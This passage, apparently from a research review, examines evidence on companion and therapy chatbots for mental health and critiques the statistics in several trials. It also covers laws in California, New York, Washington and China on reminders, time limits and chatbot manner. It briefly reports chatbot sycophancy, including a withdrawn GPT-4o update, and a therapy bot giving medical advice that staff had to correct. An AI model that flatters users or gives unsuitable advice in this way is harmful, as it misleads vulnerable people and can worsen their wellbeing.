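### Better moods within a session, and one decline over the week

Mood improved during the daily sessions in every group. The trend was clearest in the mild-distress group and was not significant in the anxiety-dominant group (p = 0.17). This fits the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, in which a caring chatbot briefly relieved loneliness. But everyone in the diary study had a chatbot, so the improvement could also have come from taking a ten-minute break to do something enjoyable.

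The anxiety-dominant group's average mood fell over the week. The decline was significant from day 1 to day 5 (p = 0.028) and from day 1 to day 6 (p = 0.024), but not over the whole week (p = 0.07). The researchers describe this group as the most emotionally reactive, although it was not the most distressed at the start.

The researchers tested many combinations of first and last days. Of the 41 results they list across the four groups, only those two were significant, and both cover almost the same days, so chance could easily explain them. Each test also used one average per day, and with 12 people, two or three having a bad week could lower the averages.

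### The fall in depression scores and the reported rebound

To test for a trend in depression, the researchers used the Mann-Kendall test, which compares each score with every later one. Its result, tau, is 1 if the later score is always higher and −1 if it is always lower. The table gives tau for the PHQ-8, so a negative number means depression tended to fall.

| Group | Week with the chatbot | Week afterwards | Both weeks |
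|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | −0.02 (p = 0.80) | 0.04 (p = 0.50) | −0.01 (p = 0.94) |
| Anxiety-dominant | 0.05 (p = 0.74) | −0.03 (p = 0.86) | 0.08 (p = 0.62) |
| Mild distress | −0.43 (p = 0.008) | 0.17 (reported p = 0.04) | −0.34 (p = 0.036) |
| High on all three | −0.21 (p = 0.037) | 0.08 (p = 0.45) | −0.34 (p = 0.001) |

Depression fell during the chatbot week in the two groups that were most depressed at the start. It then rose in the mild-distress group. The researchers call this a rebound and treat it as a warning about what happens after people stop using the chatbot.

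The p-value reported for that rebound appears to be a mistake. The reported Z, which is the size of the trend relative to its expected random variation, is 1.05, and that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29. The Z is less likely to be the misprint, because in the same group's other two results Z is about 6.1 times tau, and 6.1 times the rebound's tau of 0.174 is 1.06. The rebound was therefore probably not significant.

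Whether or not it was real, both the mild-distress group and the group with high scores on all three questionnaires were less depressed on day 14 than at the start. That is hard to reconcile with hidden deterioration, at least over two weeks.

The test was also a poor choice. The relation between Z and tau implies that the researchers joined everyone's scores from both days into one sequence, which would have 20 scores for a group of ten. Of the 190 pairs in such a sequence, 90 compare two different people on the same day, and their order is arbitrary. Comparing each person's second score with their first would have been more informative, and could have made the changes look either stronger or weaker.

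The PHQ-8 also covers the previous two weeks. On day 7, half of the period participants described came before the study, and on day 14 they described both the week with the chatbot and the week without it. The scores therefore can't cleanly separate the two weeks.

### Why depression might have fallen without a chatbot

The study had no group without a chatbot, and regression to the mean would lower the scores of people grouped together because they had scored high. People also tend to report more negative feelings the first time they answer a questionnaire. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, call this initial elevation and describe several studies that found it, but say the evidence is not entirely consistent.

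Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not just spontaneous remission*, measured such a fall in 3,452 depressed patients at a Swedish online psychiatry clinic. Between when patients applied for help and just before treatment began, their depression scores fell by 0.38 SD, from 25.5 to 23.1 points on a 54-point scale. Less than a fifth of the fall was related to how long patients had waited, so most of it would have happened even with a short gap between questionnaires.

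Those patients had sought help and had seen a clinician in the meantime, so volunteers in a diary study wouldn't necessarily show the same fall. But if a study had taken its first measurement when patients applied, an improvement that came before the treatment would have looked like an effect of it. In the diary study, an improvement that the chatbot didn't cause could have looked like an effect of the chatbot in the same way.

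Without a control group, the study also can't show whether the four profiles moderate a chatbot's effect. The researchers tested each group's trend separately instead of testing whether the groups differed. The study could reliably detect a difference in average change between the mild-distress and healthy groups only if that difference was almost a full standard deviation.

As a reasonable precaution, the researchers also excluded anyone with an earlier medical or psychological diagnosis, so even the group with high scores on all three questionnaires contained nobody with diagnosed depression or anxiety. The results may not apply to people with more serious or longer-lasting conditions, and proposals to protect vulnerable users are often meant for those people.

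### Mentors, friends, antagonists and romantic partners

The researchers sorted the characters into four types. Mood rose by 0.25 to 0.75 points on the emoji scale in all four user groups when people talked to mentor or supportive-friend characters. Results varied more for the other two types.

| Group | Change with a romantic partner | Change with an antagonist |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.30 | 0.19 |
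| Anxiety-dominant | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Mild distress | 0.00 | 1.17 |
| High on all three | −0.12 | 0.31 |

Mood fell only among people who scored high on all three questionnaires and talked to a romantic character, and the fall was small and not significant at the usual level. The researchers nevertheless call romantic characters a particularly high-risk choice for vulnerable users. They also write that the benefits of romance were weaker in the anxiety-dominant group, although that group's mood rose the most.

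Their case against antagonists is even weaker. They suggest closer monitoring of people who prefer these characters, but mood rose in every group, and the largest increase in the table was in the mild-distress group talking to antagonists. The interviews offer better support. One person said that a harsh character had fueled their anger and stayed in their head afterwards, which an emoji picked a few minutes into a conversation would not capture.

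Participants chose their own characters, so these differences may reflect who wanted a romance or an argument that week. Randomly assigning characters would solve this, though people might then respond differently to a romance they hadn't asked for. The ten participants were also spread across four types, leaving only two or three for each.

### Why the healthy group had the most flagged content

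The researchers ran 17,305 exchanges, each a message and its reply, through OpenAI's moderation software and checked the flagged exchanges themselves. The software screens for harassment, hate, self-harm, sex and violence. It flagged 24% of exchanges in the healthy group, compared with 11% in the mild-distress group, 9% in the group with high scores on all three questionnaires and 6% in the anxiety-dominant group.

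Almost all of the healthy group's flags were for violence or harassment. In one example of violence, from the anxiety-dominant group, the user and a villain from a Japanese comic act out a sword fight. One example of harassment is a joke to Spider-Man about "fat cats". Much of what the software flagged was therefore probably ordinary fiction, and the healthy group may have included more fans of violent stories. Participants averaged about 170 exchanges each, so a few such fans could account for much of the gap.

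Self-harm, by contrast, made up a larger share of exchanges in the group with high scores on all three questionnaires (0.6%) than in the healthy group (0.4%). But these were only 26 and 36 exchanges, too few to establish a difference, and some were fiction. In one, a participant asked Walter White, the drug dealer from *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison, and the chatbot answered in character that it would choose death. The researchers worry that the software could not tell such role-play from a real crisis. Counting flagged messages would be a poor way to find vulnerable users in any case, because it would have mainly identified people in the healthy group.

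The researchers argue instead that vulnerable people's risky exchanges were more irregular. In the healthy group, the stretch between the first and last flagged exchanges usually covered 40% to 50% of a day's conversation. In the anxiety-dominant group, it varied from 5% on one day to more than 60% on another. But the healthy group had about 320 flagged exchanges a day and the anxiety-dominant group about 20. Averages from so few exchanges would vary more even if both groups behaved the same way.

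### Grouping people by their relationship with the chatbot

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) took 467 British and American users from an earlier survey and grouped them by how they related to a chatbot instead of by their symptoms. Most had named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. The grouping used five measures, including how useful people found the chatbot, how much they felt in tune with it and how much they saw it as part of themselves.

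Sahandi and Banks used latent profile analysis, which estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group. Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend this kind of method over k-means when groups overlap. Sahandi and Banks found five profiles, ranging from people who treated the chatbot as an object to people who had an intimate bond with it.

The most bonded group was the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point scale, while those who treated the chatbot as an object were the loneliest, at 4.05. This does not fit the idea that closeness to a chatbot is mainly a sign of isolation. But the most bonded group had only about 30 people, and participants were surveyed only once, so the data cannot show whether the bond relieved loneliness or less lonely people formed bonds more easily. The profiles explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness, so a person's attachment to a chatbot is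 a poor guide to whether they are lonely.

The profiles explained far more (34%) of the variation in how much people felt the chatbot met their need for closeness. But some of this is to be expected, because feeling in tune with the chatbot was one of the measures used to define the profiles.

An earlier study had a more serious version of this problem. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) sorted 404 regular users of companion chatbots into seven groups. Two groups had similarly high levels of problematic use, but only one was lonely. The researchers present this as evidence that similar use leads to markedly different outcomes for different people. However, they used loneliness, among other characteristics, to describe and separate the groups, so it cannot also serve as an outcome. The average silhouette was −0.04, so the typical person was about as close to another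 group as to their own.

Their regression is more useful because it tested a moderator directly. Longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness among people who enjoyed the company of someone close to them, but not among people who enjoyed it less (interaction 0.054, p = 0.049). Liu and colleagues suggest that the first group may feel that using a chatbot takes time away from someone they value. The result is barely significant and comes from an exploratory analysis, but it conflicts with the idea that chatbots are worst for people without close relationships.

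To test whether symptom profiles moderate a chatbot's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people within each profile to a chatbot or another activity. Detecting a difference of 0.3 SD between the effects in just two profiles would take about 1,400 people, 700 from each. The mild-distress profile made up a tenth of the diary study's sample, so finding 700 such people could mean screening about 7,000 users. Researchers could avoid sorting people into profiles by entering the three questionnaire scores into the model separately, each with its own interaction term. They could then also see whether anxiety matters after accounting for depression and loneliness, which they can't learn by comparing four mixed groups.

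## Therapy and well-being chatbots for people with symptoms

The diary study of role-play companions had no control group and excluded anyone with a diagnosis. Trials of therapy chatbots often recruit people because of their symptoms and compare them with people who have no chatbot. These trials provide the best evidence that a chatbot can help depressed people, although in many of them the comparison group was only on a waiting list.

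### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot on a generative language model, which writes its own replies instead of selecting prepared ones. They trained it on dialogues based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot with 210 American adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had clinically significant depression or general anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems.

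The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, then remained available without prompts for another four. The table shows average changes in PHQ-9 depression scores, taken from the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

| Time since the start | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
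|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 |
| Eight weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 |

Both differences are about 0.6 standard deviations (SD) of the individual changes, though the trial's own statistical model may give a different figure. The published effect on anxiety was 0.84 SD (95% CI 0.38 to 1.30) after four weeks and 0.79 SD (0.32 to 1.26) after eight.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports the best-known result, a 51% fall in depression among people given access to Therabot. People on the waiting list improved about half as much, so access to Therabot explains only about half of that fall.

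Participants spent an average of 6.18 hours with Therabot, more than twice the total in the four-week ChatGPT trial. They often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, told Dartmouth that the team had not expected people to treat the software almost like a friend.

Staff read every reply after Therabot sent it and contacted participants to correct inappropriate ones. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct replies, for example when Therabot gave medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users, although some users may have needed several. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by trained staff, and Heinz said no generative AI was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own.

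### What a waiting list adds to the effect

Unlike the diary study, a trial with a waiting-list control group can account for regression to the mean and the passage of time. Only seven people left the Therabot trial, so dropout was not a serious concern.

But the Therabot group also had daily prompts, something new to do and a reason to expect improvement. All participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. People on a waiting list may also put off seeking other help because they expect treatment soon, and so improve less than they would have outside a study.

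If any friendly daily exercise lowered PHQ-9 scores by 1 point through attention and expectation, and waiting held people back by half a point, only 2 of the 3.5 points would come from the content of the conversations. Nobody knows the real split. Heinz and colleagues tried to have similar contact with both groups, which would reduce the problem, and they call for a trial with an active control, a comparison group that also gets something to do.

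Jacobson described the results as comparable to the best outpatient therapy. The researchers did not assign anyone to a therapist, so this comparison relies on other studies with different patients.

### A well-being app for students

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app meant to keep people well. Users report their mood, have a short conversation with a chatbot called Sunnie, and get a suggested activity, such as writing in a journal or complimenting a friend. The researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to the app or a waiting list for six weeks in autumn 2024.

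The app group was asked to use Flourish at least two days a week. Students reported an average of 3.49 days, though the paper's figures for each two-week period work out at about 2.6. Either way, use was light, at roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week.

By the sixth week, positive feelings such as calm were 0.33 SD higher in the app group than in the waiting group. Belonging and resilience also improved more with the app. Loneliness fell in both groups, but by about 0.15 points more in the app group. That difference is roughly 0.1 SD if the UCLA-3 loneliness scale was scored from 3 to 9. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

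The evidence for the benefits is fairly weak. The p-values for the six main improvements ranged from 0.02 to just under 0.05, so none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Because the outcomes overlap, a general expectation of feeling better could have raised several of them at once. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and De Freitas, who also led the experiments on companion chatbots, advises the company and owns shares in it.

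Cachia and colleagues tested whether Flourish's effects depended on students' mental health at the start and found no significant moderators after correcting for multiple tests. About 350 students completed the last survey. Even with adjustment for starting scores, a trial of that size could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.4 SD between the more distressed half and the rest, and the correction raises that threshold. If Flourish had improved positive feelings by 0.44 SD in the more distressed half and 0.22 SD in the other, the trial would probably have missed the difference.

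The null result makes a very large difference unlikely, such as a strong benefit for half the students and equally strong harm for the other half. But the result applies to ordinary students, and a sample like this contains too few people with severe depression to show how they would respond.

### Group therapy, usual care and ordinary ChatGPT

*Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (Schoshani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with a more demanding comparison. The trial assigned 995 university students who reported psychological distress to 12 weeks of a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), students given the AI platform were less anxious at the end than those in group therapy.

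Attention alone is unlikely to explain that result, since group therapy also provides plenty of it. Convenience might explain it, because a student can open an app at any hour but has to turn up for a group. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults* reports that the researchers see the AI as an addition to care or an early intervention.

Results have been less encouraging where people already had access to care. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) gave the chatbot Wysa to patients waiting for talking therapy from Britain's National Health Service. Over 12 weeks, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Both groups had about six sessions of ordinary treatment during that time.

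Only 46 people completed that trial, though the researchers had calculated that they needed 393. After adjustment, the group without Wysa did 0.28 points better, with a confidence interval from 2.8 points better with Wysa to 3.4 points worse. A benefit as large as Therabot's is therefore unlikely, but a smaller useful one is possible. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes another trial, in which access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year.

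The most informative comparison for this subject is between a therapy chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to one of three groups for three weeks. The first group used ChatMind, an app that helps people define a problem and find a small step toward solving it. The second talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. The third had no chatbot. Participants in the first two groups were meant to have nine conversations each.

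| Comparison | Difference in PHQ-9 change (points) | Effect (SD, 95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind and no chatbot | −2.67 | −0.47 (−0.84 to −0.11) |
| ChatGPT and no chatbot | −2.47 | −0.44 (−0.82 to −0.06) |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | −0.19 | −0.03 (−0.46 to 0.39) |

Both chatbots appeared to reduce depression, and neither was clearly better than the other. The last interval is so wide that either chatbot could have outperformed the other by almost as much as both outperformed no chatbot. Neither significantly changed anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. Kuta and colleagues note that improvements of about 2.5 points are smaller than the 3.3 points that researchers commonly treat as the smallest change patients would care about. Therabot's effect was just large enough to meet that threshold.

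### Averages across trials

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, mostly find a small to moderate benefit for depression and little for anxiety. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (Hang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cover chatbots that use cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a third meta-analysis, which covers only generative chatbots. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms with a chatbot.

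| Meta-analysis | Trials | Depression (SD, 95% CI) | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang and colleagues | 15 | −0.36 (−0.51 to −0.20) | Not significant after correction for publication bias |
| Yuan, Dong and colleagues | 10 | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| Generative chatbots, in Yesil | 20 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |

The first two agree partly because eight of the ten trials in the smaller one are also in the larger. Most of those trials used chatbots that select prepared replies, so little can be learned from them about tools such as ChatGPT. The estimate for generative chatbots is smaller, and a more cautious calculation widened its interval to include zero (−0.46 to 0.04). Fourteen of the 20 trials behind the estimate had a high risk of bias.

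Effects can also vary widely between trials, which an average does not show. Yuan, Dong and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new, similar trial could be anywhere from a very large benefit (−1.15 SD) to a moderate harm (0.34 SD). They suggest that chatbots do little for anxiety because chatbots seldom use exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear. Only one of the ten trials in their analysis included it.

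Hang and colleagues found smaller effects in trials with a waiting list or assessment-only control (0.20 SD) than in trials that used written information (0.38 SD) or active controls (0.49 SD). This is the opposite of what we would expect if waiting lists inflate effects. But the active-control group included two Chinese student trials that had unusually large effects, of about 0.8 SD, and used an e-book as the control. The trials differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how a waiting list changes the measured effect.

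In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of student trials, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 SD against inactive or minimal controls but showed no reliable advantage over another conversational program (0.17 SD in the other program's favor, −0.58 to 0.91). The second estimate rests on only two comparisons and is compatible with a substantial difference in either direction.

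### Whether people with worse symptoms gain more

Some of the meta-analyses compare trials by how ill their participants were. The table shows reductions in depression, so a positive number is a benefit. "Subclinical" means people had symptoms but not necessarily a disorder.

| Participants | Hang and colleagues (SD, 95% CI) | Yuan, Dong and colleagues (SD, 95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 0.32 (−0.01 to 0.64) | 0.34 (0.09 to 0.58) |
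| Subclinical | 0.47 (0.25 to 0.68) | 0.23 (0.11 to 0.36) |
| Nonclinical | 0.12 (−0.08 to 0.32) | 0.47 (−0.40 to 1.34) |

The two orderings contradict each other, and neither set of differences is statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.67). The teams also classified three of the same trials differently. For example, a trial of women who had recently given birth is classed as nonclinical in the first analysis and clinical in the second.

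Comparing trials is a poor way to find a moderator. Both teams found larger benefits in younger people, and many of the subclinical trials recruited students, so an apparent effect of severity could be an effect of age. A better analysis would pool individual records from many trials and test whether the treatment's effect depends on each person's starting score.

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a two-week pilot study, reports that people with worse symptoms at the start improved much more. Regression to the mean alone could produce that pattern. The researchers warn that few of their participants had severe symptoms.

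Few trials include the most severely ill. The Wysa trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts or a score above 15 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. These precautions are sensible when a tool is unproven, but they mean that the people at greatest risk are the least studied.

People with worse symptoms may be more likely to drop out of studies, though the evidence is limited. In the trial of ChatMind and ChatGPT, 37% of participants did not complete the final survey. The odds of completing it were about 8% lower for each extra point on a 20-point scale of depression and how much it limits daily life (p = 0.05). PHQ-9 scores did not significantly predict who completed it. If the people who dropped out were those the chatbots had failed to help, the results would overstate how well the chatbots worked.

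### Who got worse

A therapy can help on average while making some patients worse. To detect this, researchers have to compare how many people deteriorate with and without treatment, because some would get worse anyway. *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy* reports this comparison from a trial of self-help without a chatbot for socially anxious students. Three months after treatment, deterioration was 9.4 percentage points less common with digital self-help than on the waiting list, but the uncertainty interval ranged from 21.2 points less common to 2.4 points more common.

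Chatbot trials have more often counted safety incidents than people whose symptoms worsened. Kuta and colleagues report no incidents, and the Therabot team counted the times its staff stepped in, but neither count shows how many people became more depressed. Yesil notes that trials of generative chatbots reported little about safety and seldom followed people for more than three months.

If changes in depression followed a bell curve, a rough estimate from the Therabot figures is that about 3% of the Therabot group and 10% of the waiting group worsened by 5 points or more in the first four weeks. The changes varied about equally in the two groups (SDs of 6.12 and 6.03 points). If Therabot had greatly helped some people and harmed others, the changes would normally have varied more in the Therabot group. Both results are mildly reassuring, but neither would reveal serious harm to a handful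 of people.

The Wysa trial has the opposite pattern. The standard deviation of depression scores rose from 5.1 to 6.6 points among people with Wysa and fell from 4.4 to 3.8 among those without it. The scores could have spread out because the chatbot suited some patients and upset others. One patient told the researchers that someone in a vulnerable state might take its tone as sarcastic or critical. But the groups had only 30 and 16 people, so a few unusual scores could produce the same difference.

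### Why therapy chatbots might help where companions have not

The Therabot team argues in *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) that companion chatbots can be very engaging but that nobody has trained or evaluated them for treating clinical symptoms. None of the trials above compared a therapy chatbot with a companion such as Replika, so any explanation of a difference between the two is mostly guesswork.

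Structure is the best-tested explanation. ChatMind used a therapeutic method and led people toward a goal, while ChatGPT did neither, yet depression fell by about the same amount with both. The trial was too small to rule out a useful advantage for structure. It also gave the ChatGPT group some structure by setting a schedule and telling them to discuss what was bothering them, which someone chatting casually to a companion wouldn't have.

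Limiting sessions might keep a chatbot from displacing other people, but these trials did not compare limited with unlimited access. Therabot's users improved even though they could talk to it whenever they liked, so a strict limit doesn't seem necessary for people to benefit over a month or two.

The trials also did not test human monitoring by comparing people who used a supervised chatbot with people who used the same chatbot unsupervised. Staff who correct bad advice could prevent harm to a few people without changing the average outcome much. Knowing that a professional might step in could also make people feel cared for.

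Another difference is that therapy trials mainly measure symptoms, whereas companion trials usually measure loneliness, and a person can become less depressed without making any friends. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a meta-analysis, found that older people's loneliness fell by 0.35 SD and their depression by 0.46 SD after they used conversational programs or robots. These figures compare scores before and after use, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The choice of outcome also can't explain the French trial's results, since daily personal conversations with AI increased both loneliness and depression.

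Who took part may matter more than any of this. Participants in the French trial had not necessarily wanted to confide in AI. Kuta and colleagues recruited partly through a well-being app and offered no reward except access to ChatMind, so their volunteers were probably keen to try AI therapy. Those not given a chatbot had to wait three weeks for access. Even ordinary ChatGPT seemed to reduce depression under those conditions.

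## Default settings: reminders, time limits and the chatbot's manner

People in the therapy trials had signed up for treatment, but most other people use a chatbot with whatever settings its maker chose. A default is a setting that applies until the user changes it, such as a reminder to take a break after an hour. Defaults apply to everyone at first, so a company or legislator can use them without knowing who is lonely or depressed.

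Researchers have tested a chatbot's manner far more thoroughly than the reminders that several laws now require. The table lists the randomized studies of each setting.

| Setting | Randomized test | Test of a different effect in vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | None known | None known |
| Daily time limits | None known, only complete breaks from AI | None known |
| Notices that the chatbot is not human | None known | None known |
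| Less warmth | British trial, four weeks | Only for warmth combined with emotional topics |
| Less agreement | American trial, three weeks | For weak social networks, not for loneliness |
| Prompts to contact people | Only as part of the Flourish app | Flourish, by mental health at the start |
| Memory of earlier conversations | British trial, four weeks | None known |
| Messages that the chatbot sends first | Only as part of apps such as Therabot | None known |

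### What California and New York require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because this definition depends on what the software can do, an assistant may count as a companion, and CalMatters (2025) names ChatGPT among the products affected. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, video game characters that cannot discuss anything outside the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers.

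New York's law on "AI companions" took effect in November 2025, two months before California's. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* gives Character.AI as an example of a companion. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) contains the wording of the law's reminder rule. Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* describes the crisis rules, and Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* describes the penalties.

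| Duty | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would be misled, and for all known minors | For all users when they start, at most once a day |
| Reminder during long conversations | Every three hours for known minors, with advice to take a break | Every three hours for all users, with no advice about breaks |
| Crisis protocol | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to crisis services, and publish the protocol | Make reasonable efforts to detect such messages, and refer users to crisis services |
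| Enforcement | Lawsuits by people harmed, for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |

From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. These counts will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in distress or that the software had become better at detecting distress. They also will not show whether the referrals helped.

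California's SB 243 does not require Replika to show a notice or a break reminder to an adult who knows it is software. An earlier draft of the bill would have required reminders every three hours for all users, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The draft would also have required companies to take reasonable steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. Neither rule is in the final law, which James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called "heavily watered down" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

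Washington State's approach is closer to New York's. From January 1, 2027, companies must remind adults every three hours, and minors every hour, that the chatbot is not human (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*). They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human (Mayer Brown, 2026).

### Break reminders

A break reminder interrupts a long conversation to suggest stopping. Some companies introduced these reminders before any law required them. Character.AI announced in December 2024 that it would notify users after an hour on the app, and OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions.

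Since July 2026, China has required AI companion services to remind users how long they have been talking. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the reminder, due after every two hours of continuous use, as a duty toward users who show signs of dependence. CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction* says it applies to all users. If the first reading is right, a company has to identify dependent users before it reminds them.

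A reminder every two or three hours would miss most of the use that researchers have studied. The most active participant in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged just under 28 minutes a day. Someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes every night spends about 120 hours with it in a year and never reaches a three-hour reminder. In New York, the same person would see a notice at the start of up to 365 conversations a year. Break reminders are therefore aimed at people with very long sessions, about whom the trials provide almost no evidence.

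The closest test of a notice inside a chat is *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), which studied warnings about the chatbot's answers. The study gave a browser extension to 45 American adults who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. A second AI model in the extension checked each reply for problems such as flattery, overconfidence and claims to human feelings. In the first week, the extension recorded problems without showing them. In the second, it displayed a small label under each reply, which users could click for an explanation.

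Nearly all participants reported being more aware of the risks, but this did not necessarily change how they used the chatbot. One person reported putting less emotion into messages after noticing how often the chatbot used flattery. The study had no separate control group, and its surveys covered trust and habits such as checking answers, but not loneliness or depression.

Ordinary users might be even less attentive to the warnings, since participants could earn up to $40 for rating them. The extension flagged 44% of replies in the second week, and Elangovan and colleagues note that people tend to stop noticing repeated warnings. Break reminders that users can dismiss with one click have the same problem. Elangovan and colleagues also note that warnings that are harder to ignore may work better but disrupt what people are doing.

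### Notices that the chatbot is not human

Legislators hope that people will become less attached to a chatbot if it regularly reminds them that it is not human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, dispute this in an opinion article published in February 2026. They explain in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions are not human and become strongly attached anyway.

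They argue that reminders could even strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip about them. A reminder might therefore encourage them to confide more, and confiding tends to create closeness. Reminders could also hurt users who feel supported by a chatbot but sad that it is not a person, and might make someone with no other company feel more alone. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo adds that in extreme cases a reminder might contribute to suicidal thoughts in people who want to join the chatbot in its own world.

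Alex Bores, a New York legislator, took the opposite view in comments to Gothamist. Bores accepts that users know they are talking to AI, but says they start to treat it like a human anyway, and that a reminder would interrupt this before feelings develop.

Both sides therefore agree that the notice contains no new information, but they disagree about what happens when users are reminded of a familiar fact mid-conversation. This is a problem for the critics, because if knowing that a chatbot is software does so little to prevent attachment, it is not obvious why a reminder should cause distress or more confiding. It could do so by making the fact more vivid, but that could also have the effect Bores expects.

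Both could be right about different people. A notice might slow attachment in a new user who has friends, and upset an isolated person who has relied on the same companion for a year. Loneliness would then moderate the effect of the notice. A company could test this by measuring users' loneliness, randomly assigning them to see notices or not, and measuring loneliness again a month later. By the earlier sample-size calculation, detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between the effects in the lonelier half and the rest would take about 12,500 people, which is a small trial for a chatbot company, though a large one for a university.

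Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm when the conversation is not emotionally intense, and they want research on when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them. New York's fixed interval does not allow pauses. A notice at the start of a conversation, before the person has confided anything, seems less likely to hurt than one that appears while they are describing a bereavement, but this too is untested.

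### Daily limits

A daily limit stops or restricts use after a set amount of time. California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law), which the governor signed in September 2026, imposes time limits for minors (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). OpenAI supported the bill. China also requires time limits in a special mode for minors. None of the laws described here sets a daily limit for adults.

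Limits for minors can still become the default for adults. Under Adam's Law, companies must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

No experiment has identified a safe number of minutes, and the associations between long use and loneliness come from people who chose how long to use the chatbot. In the experiment where people gave up AI, the benefit did not depend on their previous daily use time, though the estimate was imprecise. A limit of 30 minutes a day would have affected hardly anyone in the ChatGPT trial, the source most often quoted on the dangers of heavy use.

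A strict limit could also cut off a conversation when someone most needs it. Therabot's users, for example, sometimes started conversations in the middle of the night. People who reach a limit on one app can open another. The researchers who paid people to give up AI blocked 36 services, which a single company cannot do.

### Warmth and agreement

A company can change a chatbot's manner through training or instructions without showing users anything. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable. China's rules prohibit companies from "excessively catering to users" or inducing emotional dependence.

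The trials give more support for making chatbots agree with users less than for making them less warm. People were less satisfied with their social lives after using a sycophantic chatbot than after using a neutral one, while warmth had no clear effect on mental health.

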